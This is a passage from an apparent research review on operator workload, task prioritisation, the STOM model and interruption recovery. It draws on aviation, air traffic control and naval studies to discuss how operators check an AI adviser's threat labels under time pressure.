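An air-defence version would need its own measures, such as the number of close contacts still unchecked or repeated reopening of the same contact. Operators would need the vibrating motor only while researchers built the model, which would make the method easier to accept in service. In the Psychonomic Society's *Predicting changes in cognitive workload in real time*, Andrew Heathcote, one of the researchers, recalls that the Australian navy considered the detection task too intrusive for research on submarine control rooms.

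Body signals can be poor predictors of workload in realistic work. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots who reported more mental effort as the mission went on. Brain, heart and skin signals explained only 2.2% of the variation in their workload ratings. The study's conditions differed only modestly, and larger differences might have been easier to detect. Unlike body signals, the fuel measures describe the work itself, so they also indicate what the operator needs to deal with next.

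### How early the warning must come

A forecast is useful to an overseer only if it leaves time to drop work or hand it to someone else. Suppose the overseer takes 10 seconds to notice a warning and 20 to decide what to move, the handover takes 60, and the operator's workload stays raised for another 20 seconds. The warning then has to come almost two minutes before the overload.

Heathcote suggests that software could offer help, alert a team's commander or move tasks to someone less busy. A prediction five seconds ahead could give software enough time to hold back a routine message, but the experiment does not show that it would give a commander enough time to act. A live estimate could still help a commander when an overload lasts for several minutes, because even late relief can shorten it.

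Earlier warning of high workload has to be based on the tasks that are approaching. An aircraft 60 nautical miles away at 480 knots, for example, will take seven and a half minutes to arrive. Software could enter the contacts already on the radar into a task-network model, add the checks and calls they will probably need, and forecast workload for the next few minutes. Comparing the live estimate with this forecast would show whether the operator was coping better or worse than predicted. None of these studies tested such a combination, and the forecast would still miss an attacker that appeared at short range.

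False warnings limit how often a system can usefully warn the operator. A system that makes a prediction every four seconds makes 900 an hour. If the operator is about to be overloaded in 2% of those intervals, and the system detects 90% of them but also gives a false warning in 5% of the rest, it will produce about 16 true warnings and 44 false ones an hour. The operator would get about one warning a minute, and nearly three quarters would be false. If the system waited until the predicted overload had lasted for some time, it would give fewer false warnings but leave less time to act.

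The overseer also needs to know which work to move, and a workload score of 28.9 doesn't show that. With a forecast that nine labels will need checking in the next four minutes and that the checks will take nearly seven minutes, the overseer can estimate roughly how many to pass to someone else. Kuo and colleagues built an email tool that comes closer to showing which work to move, by marking each message green, yellow or red according to the work it is likely to need. The first author used it informally for two months and found it generally effective. Similar marks on the AI's referrals could help a supervisor pick out the long cases before they delay the others.

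The busy operator may be the wrong person to receive the workload forecast, since Cummings and Mitchell's participants became fixated on their schedules. A supervisor with spare time could act on it without neglecting the contacts, if someone else on the team is free and qualified to take the work.

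## Choosing which task comes first

When nobody else can take over some of the work, the operator has to decide which tasks to do now and which to delay. Suppose two tasks arrive together on a warship. The AI has labelled an approaching aircraft hostile, and checking the label means radioing another ship, which takes five minutes. A helicopter crew also needs a new course, which takes 30 seconds to pass on. The penalty is 20 points for each minute the label stays unchecked and 10 points for each minute the helicopter waits.

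The check matters more, but the operator should call the helicopter first:

| Order | Check finished after | Call finished after | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 5 min | 5.5 min | 100 + 55 = 155 points |
| Call first | 5.5 min | 0.5 min | 110 + 5 = 115 points |

Calling first holds up the check by half a minute, which costs 10 points. Checking first holds up the call by five minutes, which costs 50. The general rule is to give each waiting task a score and start with the highest:

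score = cost of each minute's delay ÷ minutes of work

The call scores 20 and the check scores 4, so the call comes first. Doing the highest-scoring task first loses the fewest points overall if all the tasks are already waiting, each loses points at a steady rate until it is done, and the operator finishes each one before starting the next. The check's score also depends on the adviser's reliability. If the AI were wrong half as often, each minute without a check would lose about 10 points instead of 20, and the check would score only 2.

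Delay often does little harm for a while and then a great deal at once. If the aircraft will be close enough to fire in exactly five minutes, calling the helicopter first makes the check 30 seconds late. Checking first loses 40 more points to delay, so it is the better choice if missing the deadline would lose more than 40. When there is time to meet the deadlines of all the waiting tasks, the operator can do so by working in order of deadline. When time is too short, this order can be dangerous, because the operator may finish a routine report that is due now and have no time left for a missile that arrives a minute later.

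Nobody can do this arithmetic during a raid, but operators can easily remember a rough version, which is to do very short jobs first unless that would make a serious one too late. If short calls keep arriving, a long check could wait indefinitely, so the operator also needs a limit on how long a serious check may wait.

People often don't do tasks in the best order. In the experiments in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, participants did worse when tasks varied in length, because they gave too much weight to importance and neglected urgency and length. An operator who made this mistake would start with the five-minute check. *Strategic Task Management*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, describes older experiments in which tasks appeared as boxes moving along a timeline on a screen. In one of them, Tulga and Sheridan found that people had trouble anticipating what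 was coming when there were too many boxes. A real watch can be even harder, because some waiting tasks don't appear on the screen and the operator has to remember them.

### The STOM model

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, describe a model of what people do when they are too busy to do two tasks at once. They call it Strategic Task Overload Management, or STOM. A computer simulates an operator's choices in a loop:

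1. The operator is doing one task (the ongoing task) while others (the alternative tasks) wait.
2. The operator either stays with the ongoing task or leaves it. The probability depends on the attributes of all the tasks.
3. An operator who leaves picks one of the alternative tasks, which becomes the new ongoing task.
4. The loop starts again.

Each pass through the loop represents about 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots spent on any task in a busy flight simulation. The attributes work as follows:

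| Attribute | Meaning | Effect on a waiting task | Effect on the ongoing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Importance, usually set by instructions | Important tasks attract people | People stay with important tasks |
| Interest | How engaging the task is | Interesting tasks attract people | People stay with interesting tasks |
| Difficulty | Mental effort the task needs | Easy tasks attract people | People stay longer with hard tasks, according to later experiments |
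| Salience | How strongly a signal or reminder catches attention | Conspicuous tasks attract people | None, because the person is already doing the task |
| Time on task (added later) | How long the person has been doing it | None | Fatigue encourages leaving, but being nearly finished encourages staying |

Wickens and his co-authors adapted STOM from SEEV, an earlier model of where people look. SEEV stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. People look more at an area of a display if it stands out, takes little effort to look at, probably has new information and matters to their task. SEEV can also serve as a standard for where people should look, and experts come closer to it than less skilled operators do.

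STOM applies the same idea to tasks, replacing the effort of moving the eyes with the effort of switching tasks, and value with priority and interest. It has no direct counterpart to expectancy. This omission matters for an operator with an AI adviser, because someone who expects the advice to be right has little reason to look at the evidence behind it.

### How often people switch

To put numbers into the model, Wickens and colleagues combined results from 31 experiments. Across 25 estimates, people stayed with the ongoing task 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). In many of these experiments, participants had to do two tasks equally often and in a random order, so they would have stayed half the time if they had no preference.

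In eleven experiments that offered a choice between an easier task and a harder one, people chose the easier task 63% of the time on average, give or take 5 percentage points. The rate ranged from 45% to 73% across experiments, so people slightly preferred the harder task in at least one. There was too little evidence to put reliable numbers on the other attributes. Three studies covered priority and only one explicitly compared interest with difficulty, so the researchers specified the direction of each attribute's effect but gave it no weight.

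Here is an illustrative example. An operator is writing the log while an easy chat message and a harder check of the AI's advice are waiting. If only the two averages mattered, the chances at the next choice would be:

| Choice | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing the log | | 60% |
| Answer the chat message | 0.40 × 0.63 | 25% |
| Check the AI's advice | 0.40 × 0.37 | 15% |

In the example, the operator is four times as likely to continue the log as to check the advice, even if the check is urgent. The example leaves out priority, interest and salience, and assumes that what is waiting doesn't affect how often people switch tasks.

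These percentages are better evidence of which option people tend to choose than of how long a check would wait in an operations room. Taken literally, a 40% chance of leaving every 0.7 seconds would mean that the operator writes the log for less than two seconds at a time on average. Most of the combined data come from choices made within about a second, and many of the experiments did not truly overload anyone.

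### Why a quiet adviser gets neglected

Checking an adviser that is usually right is an unattractive task for several reasons. A wrong label looks the same as a right one, so nothing prompts the operator to check it. Most checks only confirm what the AI said, which makes them dull. They are also fairly hard, because the operator has to gather evidence and compare it with the label. The chat message, by contrast, arrives with an alert, comes from another person and takes a few seconds to answer.

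The size of the salience effect is uncertain, but even a simple reminder seems to help. Wickens and colleagues estimate that a sound is 12% more salient than a visual signal, based on how fast people switch tasks. They also cite a study of interruptions in intensive care where a task with a visible reminder had a 28% advantage over one without.

The AI's warnings draw some attention themselves, so an operator is more likely to examine a contact the AI has warned about than one it hasn't. This helps the operator catch false warnings but not attackers the AI has missed.

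Priority is the only attribute that could favour the check, so it matters whether people act on it. Skipping a check can be sensible when little is at stake, but it is serious when an error would be disastrous and the check is still dull, inconspicuous and hard. *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) addresses this situation more directly than the STOM experiments. It examines how workload and task priority affect people's reliance on an AI aid that explains itself.

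### Whether priority changes what people do

Researchers have tested STOM mainly with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery and its tracking, fuel, gauge and radio tasks. In *Workload overload modeling*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014) let participants switch freely between the four tasks and recorded which one they chose when two needed attention at about the same time. Participants switched less when a task was harder.

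Published findings differ on whether priority influences task switching. Gutzwiller's dissertation reports that it did in its first experiment. The 2015 review described the influence found in 2014 as small. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, reported no influence of priority in their task battery experiment. The 2015 review also notes that, across three experiments with the battery, participants favored an easy and conspicuous task over one they considered more interesting and more important. This suggests that operators may not check an AI simply because they know it matters.

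*Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking* (Zabala, 2020) repeated the task battery experiment with an eye tracker added. Zabala planned to test 80 people, but the COVID-19 pandemic cut this to 27 students. Each did ten minutes with easy tracking and ten with hard tracking. Zabala told one group to prioritise tracking and the other to treat all the tasks equally.

The students evidently understood the instructions. The tracking-priority group gave tracking an average priority score of 5.5, against 2.3 in the other group. But they did not switch to tracking significantly more often than the other group, or leave it significantly less often. With 27 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Before hearing the instructions, the tracking-priority group had also rated tracking as much less important than the other group did.

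The effect of difficulty was the opposite of Zabala's prediction. Students switched to tracking about 24 times when it was hard and 20 times when it was easy, probably because the hard target drifted more and needed more frequent correction. It is hard to separate a task's difficulty from how often it needs attention, and an AI's advice can be difficult to check even if nothing prompts the operator to check it.

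The eye-tracking data provided little evidence that interest played a role. Zabala reports a perfect rank correlation between how many students found a task the most interesting and how long those students looked at it. But the correlation covers only four tasks, and the calculation used a viewing time of zero for gauge monitoring because no student had ranked it first. Students looked at the gauges for about 65 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for the radio panel. For each task, students who found it more interesting did not look at it significantly longer.

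Zabala also describes a 2017 experiment by Gutzwiller and Sitzman that kept difficulty constant and stressed priority heavily in the instructions. The instructions did not change how often people switched tasks or how long they spent on one. But Sato and colleagues, who used the same task battery, found clear effects on gaze and response times when they gave each participant a tracking target to meet. People may respond more to a target they can see themselves missing than to an instruction they heard before the session.

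*Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (2026) examines how priority and difficulty together affect switching when an operator supervises several tasks on separate displays. This is closer to a control room, where the evidence needed to check an AI's advice may be on a different screen from the advice.

### The robotic arm experiment

STOM's most impressive result comes from a more realistic simulation of spacecraft work. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues had more than 50 students share their time between two tasks. In one, the students moved a robotic arm with an imaginary astronaut attached, either by hand or with an autopilot. In the other, they managed the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen and other variables, and repaired occasional faults with advice from a decision aid. They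 had to stop the arm whenever the cabin task needed more than a glance.

The aid worked in the first six trials. In the seventh, it reported a fault but unexpectedly gave no diagnosis or advice. The researchers used a head tracker to estimate how long the students looked at each task, before and during a fault, with and without the aid's help. This gave eight averages, four for students with the autopilot and four for those moving the arm by hand.

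A score that added each task's interest, salience and difficulty accounted for 96% of the variation in these averages, but the researchers chose this formula after seeing the data. The original formula also added priority, and it subtracted difficulty on the assumption that people avoid hard tasks. The researchers dropped priority, and they switched to adding difficulty because students had spent more time on whichever task was harder. Some of the ratings came from only 11 students, and the researchers used another analysis to estimate difficulty in the trial that had no advice. With only eight averages and this much freedom to adjust the model, a close fit is much weaker evidence for it than a correct prediction made beforehand.

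This was not a strong test of priority either, because the researchers had told every student that the two tasks were equally important. The researchers suggest that priority had little influence because people hear about it only before they start, whereas they experience interest, salience and difficulty throughout the task. This is plausible, but an experiment that varied the priorities and sometimes displayed them would test it better.

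People seem to avoid starting a hard task, then have trouble leaving it once they have started. An operator might put off a difficult check for too long, then become so absorbed in it that they fail to answer radio calls.

Losing the aid had a similar effect. During a fault, students using the autopilot spent 73% of their time looking at the cabin task when they had the aid's advice and 83% when they didn't, so the share left for the robotic arm fell from 27% to 17%. When an AI adviser stops working, operators can end up paying less attention to unrelated duties.

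### How pilots prioritise

Aviation provides evidence from people who have more at stake and have practised their priorities. Flight instructors teach pilots to "aviate, navigate, communicate", in that order. Hoover's *Prioritizing Tasks in the Cockpit* reviews how well pilots follow it.

In 1994, Raby and Wickens had 30 student pilots fly three simulated landing approaches with low, medium and high workloads. The pilots did more important tasks closer to the best time. The most successful pilots used quiet periods to finish separate jobs. But as the workload increased, some pilots flew badly enough to create dangerous situations. Wickens and colleagues add that priority affected how long pilots stayed with a task, but not necessarily how likely they were to switch to it. A pilot may therefore start an important task too late, even if they then give it plenty of attention.

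*Strategic Task Management* describes two similar studies, a helicopter simulation by Segal and Wickens and a landing simulation by Raby, Wickens and Marsh. Busy pilots mostly kept to the priorities the researchers had set. They did low-priority tasks less accurately or dropped them, rather than moving them to a quieter time. If operators behave the same way, a check they skip during a rush may never happen, even if they have ten free minutes afterwards. A wrong label could then stay on the display and mislead the next watch.

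Some of these pilots also had forecasts of when their workload would rise or fall, and they did better on many of the tasks than pilots without them. Other studies in the chapter found that forecasts could do harm if they were unreliable or took too much attention to read.

Radio calls are especially likely to displace more important work. In an experiment by Hoover and Russ-Eft, pilots put tasks in the wrong order up to 47% more often when the interruption was a communications task than when it was a visual navigation task. This is a problem for an operator with an AI adviser, because a call can distract from checking the advice or be the best source of evidence about it, and the operator may not know which until the other person has spoken.

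### Prioritisation errors in accident reports

A correct priority can become wrong while a person is following it. On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear malfunction. Other crew members warned several times that fuel was critically low. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people. As Hoover notes, the landing gear deserved attention at first, but the fuel became more urgent with every minute. A captain using the scoring rule would have had to keep re-estimating the harm from delay.

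In 1996, Chou, Madhavan and Funk reviewed 324 accident reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board and 470 incident reports from a NASA database. They found significant prioritisation errors in 23% of the accidents and 49% of the incidents.

These percentages do not show how much prioritisation errors raise the risk of an accident, because the reviewers did not look at flights that went well. The 23% rate in accidents would be only slightly higher than normal if pilots made such errors on 20% of safe flights, but 23 times as high if they made them on 1%. The incident figure also depends on which events people chose to report, since NASA's system is voluntary.

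Hindsight is another problem, because a reviewer who knows that the aircraft ran out of fuel can easily see which task should have come first. *Strategic Task Management* points out that even when the crew clearly chose badly, the report may not show whether the cause was poor training, stress, cockpit design or bad procedures. The counts are good evidence that experienced people can get their priorities wrong, but a navy can't use them to estimate how often its operators will.

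### A fixed order or the worst problem first

In *Flight Crew Task Management in Non-Normal Situations*, Schutte and Trujillo watched 16 airline pilots deal with a problem they had no checklist for. Each acted as captain on a simulated flight over the ocean, while a first officer working with the researchers flew the aircraft. A large fuel leak developed near an engine, beyond the fuel-flow sensor, so the reading looked normal. The best response was to shut down the engine and divert to the nearest suitable airport.

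The researchers asked the pilots about every five minutes what they were concentrating on. The pilots named the aircraft's systems 46% of the time, the mission (including fuel, weather and the flight plan) 36% of the time, and the aircraft's position and altitude 18% of the time. The researchers then used video recordings and the pilots' remarks to work out how each pilot set priorities.

| How the pilot divided their own work | Pilots | Shut down the engine |
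|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: aviate, navigate, communicate, manage systems | 8 | 1 |
| Most serious problem first | 4 | 4 |
| Whatever event or interruption came up | 3 | 3 |
| Whichever task had a clear procedure | 1 | 1 |

All seven pilots who left the engine running had used the fixed order, which puts the aircraft's systems last. Pilots who put the most serious problem first took an average of 57 minutes to shut down the engine, compared with 89 minutes for those who followed events.

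The difference between the fixed order and the other approaches is large, but the researchers labelled each pilot's approach using the same recordings that showed how well the pilot performed. A pilot who spent a long time on the fuel leak and then shut down the engine would look like someone who put the most serious problem first. The scenario also favoured that approach, since the main problem was in the systems and somebody else was already flying. A single pilot in bad weather might do much better with the fixed order.

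The fixed order was more useful for monitoring. Five of the nine pilots who shut down the engine used it to check regularly on everything else, and Schutte and Trujillo favour combining it with work on the most serious problem. These checks could also reveal more about the leak. For example, the rudder's position showed that the engines were producing unequal thrust.

An operator with an AI adviser could work in a similar way, dealing with the most dangerous contact first and regularly running through a short list of checks that includes the AI's recent labels. The list would remind the operator to do these checks even when nothing on the screen prompts them. The main weakness of putting the most serious problem first is that the operator may be relying on the AI to identify it, and regularly checking the AI's labels would help with that too.

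### Whether training helps

Training can improve prioritisation, at least in the short term. Hoover and Russ-Eft tested university flight students who were about equally good at prioritising, then trained some of them specifically in this skill. Two weeks later, the trained students made fewer multitasking errors, by as much as 56%, while the others had not changed significantly. Hoover acknowledges that the experiment did not test longer-term effects.

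In 1968, Gabriel and Burrows trained US Marine aviators to prioritise cockpit tasks and to take in all the information they needed from the instruments before looking outside again. The trained aviators were much better at spotting targets outside the aircraft, even several months later. The training taught a specific routine for moving between tasks, which may be easier to remember under pressure than a general instruction about what matters most.

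Hoover suggests letting pilots experience overload in a simulator, filming the session and having them review their choices afterwards. The same method would suit operators with an AI adviser. An instructor could put several wrong labels into a simulated raid, then show the operators when each label appeared and what they were doing instead of checking it. Repeating the exercise with new errors several months later would test whether they had learned to make time for checks or only to expect wrong labels in that exercise.

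## Pausing and resuming tasks

Prioritizing one task often means interrupting another. An operator with an AI adviser may pause a human-only task to check the AI, leave a check half done, or hold the AI's output until they have time for it.

| Pause | What the wait can cost | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a human-only task to check the AI | The operator's place in the task, and the time of anyone waiting for them | Nothing. A helicopter crew with half an instruction stays on its old course |
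| Leaving a check half done | The operator's memory of the evidence, which also goes out of date | An adviser's label stays on the display, where others may think someone has checked it. A system that acts unless stopped goes ahead when the veto time runs out |
| Holding the AI's output or action | Time in which the operator could have acted | An adviser takes no action, and the threat keeps approaching |

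One short phone call could use up Patriot's whole 15-second veto time.

When the software holds an action, the operator can judge how urgent it is only if the software still shows the recommendation. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes software that withholds two ships' conversation about minor weapons faults from a third ship because it seems irrelevant there. If the third ship then has a major failure and must pass weapons control to one of the others, its controller will know too little to choose easily between them.

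### The steps of an interruption

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, divide an interruption into four steps:

1. An alert, such as a ringing phone, announces the new task.
2. During the interruption lag, before the new task starts, the person has a chance to note where they are in the old one.
3. The person does the interrupting task.
4. During the resumption lag, the person has returned to the old task but has not yet taken a useful action on it.

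The task switching in their experiment resembles leaving a human-only task to check an AI. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned simulated tank missions. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the software switched them to a radar display for about 30 seconds. There they confirmed the automation's "hostile" and "neutral" labels and classified the contacts it could not. Eight participants had an eight-second warning before each switch, during which they could think but not use the mouse or keyboard. The other nine had no warning.

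The participants talked aloud as they worked. Those who received a warning prepared to return to the task on an average of 13.5 of 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. Most of the preparation was about what to do next, such as reducing a tank's load of munitions, and the rest was about what they had just been doing.

In the first session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds, less than the eight seconds people spent waiting. By the second session the two groups no longer differed significantly, because the people without warnings had learned to resume faster. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of one or two seconds would work as well as eight, but they did not test a warning that short.

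### Why a paused task fades from memory

The suggestion comes from a theory that Altmann and Trafton (2002) set out in *Memory for goals*. A goal, in their sense, is an intention to do something, such as giving the helicopter its new height. Goals compete in memory, and the most active one at any moment directs what the person does. Each use of a goal makes it more active, and time makes it less so. Trafton and colleagues give a simplified formula, meant for periods of up to a few tens of seconds:

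activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. An operator who thinks of the helicopter's height four times in two seconds gives that goal an activation of 1.0. If the operator then thinks only about the AI's label, the activation falls to −0.3 at 30 seconds and −0.7 at 60, with most of the drop in the first 30 seconds.

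When a person returns to a paused task, the goals of the interrupting task are still fresh, so they need a cue to recall the old goal. A cue is something the person associates with the goal, and noticing it makes the goal more active in memory. According to Altmann and Trafton, the cue must be present when the pause begins, so that the person can link it to the goal, and again when they return. A half-entered course on the screen meets both conditions.

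Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found support for this in experiments with simple puzzles. People resumed a puzzle faster if they could take in visual cues before the interruption, and more slowly if the cues had changed by the time they came back. But Cummings and colleagues cite work in which cues given during the interruption lag did not speed up recovery, and in one study seemed to slow it. Cues can also distract people. In pilot tests, Trafton and colleagues found that a countdown timer could hold people's attention for the whole warning, leaving less for preparation.

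### Delays and errors after short interruptions

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured how the length of an interruption affects how quickly people resume a task. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to a task in which they followed a moving aircraft symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students took 1.55 seconds on average to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work.

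The second experiment used longer interruptions, and the researchers analysed data from 11 students. The delays in the table come from the curve they fitted to the results. An error is a first click that departed from the student's usual order of steps.

| Length of interruption | Resumption lag | Errors on return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.2 s | 2% |
| 8 s | 1.4 s | 6% |
| 13 s | 1.5 s | 5% |
| 23 s | 1.6 s | 9% |
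| 38 s | 1.7 s | 10% |
| 58 s | 1.8 s | 10% |

The lag begins to level off when interruptions last between 13 and 23 seconds, as the theory predicts. This may explain why Gillie and Broadbent (1989), who used interruptions of 30 seconds and almost three minutes, found no harm from length alone. In a third experiment by Monk and colleagues, resuming also took longer after more demanding interruptions, which leave less opportunity to rehearse the old goal. In puzzle experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) likewise found that people resumed more slowly after longer and more complex interruptions.

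An extra half second hardly matters on most watches. Errors matter more, and an interruption can cause them without noticeably slowing the person down. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 undergraduates repeated a sequence of seven steps, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, they judged whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, they had to stop and type a few characters before carrying on.

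| Average interruption | Wrong step just afterwards | Wrong step later on |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 s | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 s | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruption added one misplaced step for about every 25 interruptions, but it did not make the students any worse at the judgements themselves. They slowed by only about 0.3 seconds after the longer interruptions and not measurably after the shorter ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed they had lost their place. The most common mistake after an interruption was to repeat the step they had just done. Repeating part of a check wastes some time, but an operator who skips part of one may miss the evidence that a label is wrong and accept it.

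These rates apply best to procedures people carry out from memory. A list with completed steps ticked off would probably prevent most such errors. Interruptions can sometimes help. Monk and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which interruptions helped people with simple decisions and hindered them with complex ones.

### Interruptions in air traffic control

An operator who finds the right step again may still have lost track of everything else. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this with new graduates of a Chinese air traffic programme in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what will happen next.

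In the first experiment, 44 graduates guided five simulated aircraft to a landing while keeping them apart. As the third aircraft made its approach, half of the participants had to answer a phone call and pass on a message about a schedule change, which took about 15 seconds. Afterwards, this group's situation awareness averaged 73.2, compared with 86.4 for the uninterrupted group.

The scores are the graduates' own ratings, combined in a formula:

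awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Each rating is on a 100-point scale. If the phone call only made the work seem 13 points more demanding, and the graduates understood the traffic just as well, the formula would still produce the whole difference. The result is therefore better evidence that a 15-second call is a burden than that it makes controllers lose track of the traffic. The researchers did not report whether more aircraft came too close to each other.

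The second experiment compared visual and auditory tasks, with 20 graduates in each of four groups. The main task was either landing aircraft on the screen or talking to a pilot by radio. The interruption was either the phone call or a 15-second puzzle of finding faces hidden in a picture of a tree.

| Main task | Phone call | Picture puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft on the screen | 72.3 | 50.3 |
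| Talking to a pilot by radio | 66.5 | 74.5 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an interruption does more harm when it uses the same sense as the main task. The puzzle did the least harm to the radio task, so it was not simply the worse interruption. A controller can also watch the radar while on the phone, but not while searching a picture. However, each combination was tested with only one pair of tasks. There was also no uninterrupted group, so the scores rank the combinations but don't measure how much each one reduced awareness.

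For an operator with an AI adviser, the ranking suggests that reading the evidence behind a label disrupts watching the radar more than it disrupts a radio call. Checking the label by radio would disrupt the call more.

### Chat messages and missile control

The graduates had to take the call when it came, but operators often have a choice. Cummings's missile-control simulation shows how badly they can choose. 42 US Navy participants supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight and redirected them when new targets appeared. A superior also sent them questions through a chat window on the same display, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. Cummings added the questions to measure workload and situation awareness. Chat was also realistic, since it was a main means of communication between Navy ships in the 2003 Iraq war.

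The instructions repeatedly ranked retargeting missiles first and chat last. Many participants still answered every waiting question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the notice to retarget. Being chatty correlated with worse overall performance (a correlation of −0.29), accounting for about 9% of the variation. It remained a significant predictor when Cummings allowed for the experiment's other main variables (a standardised coefficient of −0.22).

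Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it followed up behaviour that nobody had planned to study. The reported p-value (0.008) also fits about 82 observations rather than 42, so the correlation probably counted two sessions from each person as if they came from different people. And the performance score included decision time, which was bound to increase when people answered chat first. The results are therefore weak evidence that chat made the decisions themselves worse. But the delay alone is a serious problem when missiles are running out of fuel, and it occurred among naval personnel who had clear instructions.

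People tend to stay with the task they are doing, and a question from a superior is hard to leave unanswered. If an AI adviser sends its referrals through the same chat window, the referrals could delay human-only tasks in the same way. Referrals could also wait behind less important messages from people.

### Forgetting to return and failing to leave

Someone who pauses a task has to remember to go back to it. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time "prospective memory". *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* notes that there is typically no outside cue to trigger it. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* attributes fatal lapses among pilots, controllers and military operators partly to stress and the overload of multitasking.

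In 1987, air traffic control interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's checklist with a new clearance. According to Cummings, the crew never finished it and tried to take off with the wing flaps set wrongly. The crash killed 154 passengers and crew. The clearance was a legitimate message and probably took little time to deal with, but nothing then prompted the crew to return to the checklist.

A written reminder does not always ensure that someone returns to a deferred task. In October 1998, two Boeing 737s over Australia were due to cross at the same height. As Cummings and colleagues recount, a controller and a supervisor noticed the conflict 90 minutes ahead and marked it for later action. Traffic then grew, a third controller joined to help, and all three overlooked the conflict. One of the aircraft raised the alarm at the last minute, too late to keep the required separation. The mark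 evidently did not catch anyone's attention when it was time to act.

The opposite failure is staying too long on one task, which researchers call fixation or cognitive tunnelling. The Eastern Airlines crew did this when they concentrated on a cockpit light while their aircraft lost height. People can also fixate on an explanation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but no instrument showed the operators that the valve was open. Hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring some of the information that contradicted them. Their actions made the problem worse, and part of the core melted. An operator who has decided that the AI is right about a contact may likewise keep explaining away the evidence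 against it.

Frequent reminders to look at other tasks stop an operator from fixating on one task, but each reminder is also an interruption, after which the operator may forget something. Changing tasks at a natural break, such as the end of an instruction, reduces both risks because there is less to remember.

Some people are better than others at finding good moments to pause a task. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, in *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*, looked at when 27 people left a difficult tracking task for something else. Those who did well on a separate test of ignoring distractions left more often when the marker was steady and close to its target than when it was drifting away. The others left about equally often at good and bad moments. The groups were small and the finding comes from only part of the data, so it would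 be a poor basis for selecting operators, but it suggests that many people will not find good stopping points without help.

### Which tasks can wait

A pause is fairly safe if the task has enough slack before its deadline, if its state will not change in the meantime, and if something visible marks the operator's place. Slack is the time that the operator can afford to be away:

slack = time to the deadline − time to finish the task − time to pick it up again

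| Task | Slack | Does its state change? | Place marker | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Usually long | No, the events are over | The half-written sentence | Yes |
| Equipment checklist | Until the equipment is needed | Rarely | Only if the operator ticks off each item | Yes, with ticks and a reminder |
| Course instruction to a helicopter | Often under a minute | Yes, the helicopter is moving | None | Better to finish first |
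| Check of a hostile label | Minutes or less | Yes | Only if the display records what the operator has checked | Briefly |
| Decision on whether to veto a launch | Seconds | Yes | The request on the screen | No |

If a task lacks a condition for pausing it, that condition can sometimes be added. An operator who must interrupt a radio call can agree on a time to call back, and the other person can then remind them. If a task's state changes during the pause, a record of the changes helps the operator catch up. Cummings and colleagues describe a table of changes that St John and others designed for a monitoring task. The table appeared to work better than replaying a video of what the person had missed. Slack is harder to add because the deadline often depends on what the enemy does.

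### The half-checked target

Suppose the AI labels an aircraft hostile and recommends engaging it. The aircraft will be close enough to attack in seven minutes. The operator spends 20 seconds reading its speed, height and heading, sees that it is climbing like an airliner, and decides to ask another ship what its radar shows. At that moment, the operator gets an urgent call that will take two minutes.

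The operator has 400 seconds left. As in the earlier example, the radio check may take 300 seconds, comparing the evidence 15 and deciding 10. Rereading the screen after the pause takes another 20. That leaves 55 seconds, so the two-minute call could put the operator about a minute over.

The operator might solve the problem by sending the question to the other ship before taking the call. If the other crew needs most of the five minutes to look at its own radar and prepare an answer, it can do so while the operator is talking. The other ship's reply also serves as a reminder to return to the check.

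The operator will probably remember some of the evidence. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interrupting people while they gathered information did not make their final choices worse overall, and that they seemed to recall part of what they had seen. But even accurate memories can mislead when the contact is moving. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, and one that was climbing may have turned and begun to descend.

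Evidence goes out of date at different rates. An airline timetable is still valid after a pause. A reply to an electronic identification query also remains useful, provided that the radar has not confused the aircraft with another one nearby. The operator needs to recheck position, height, speed and heading. They also need to recheck the recommendation, because the AI may have changed it or moved on to another contact. An operator who returns and presses "approve" could be approving something they have never checked.

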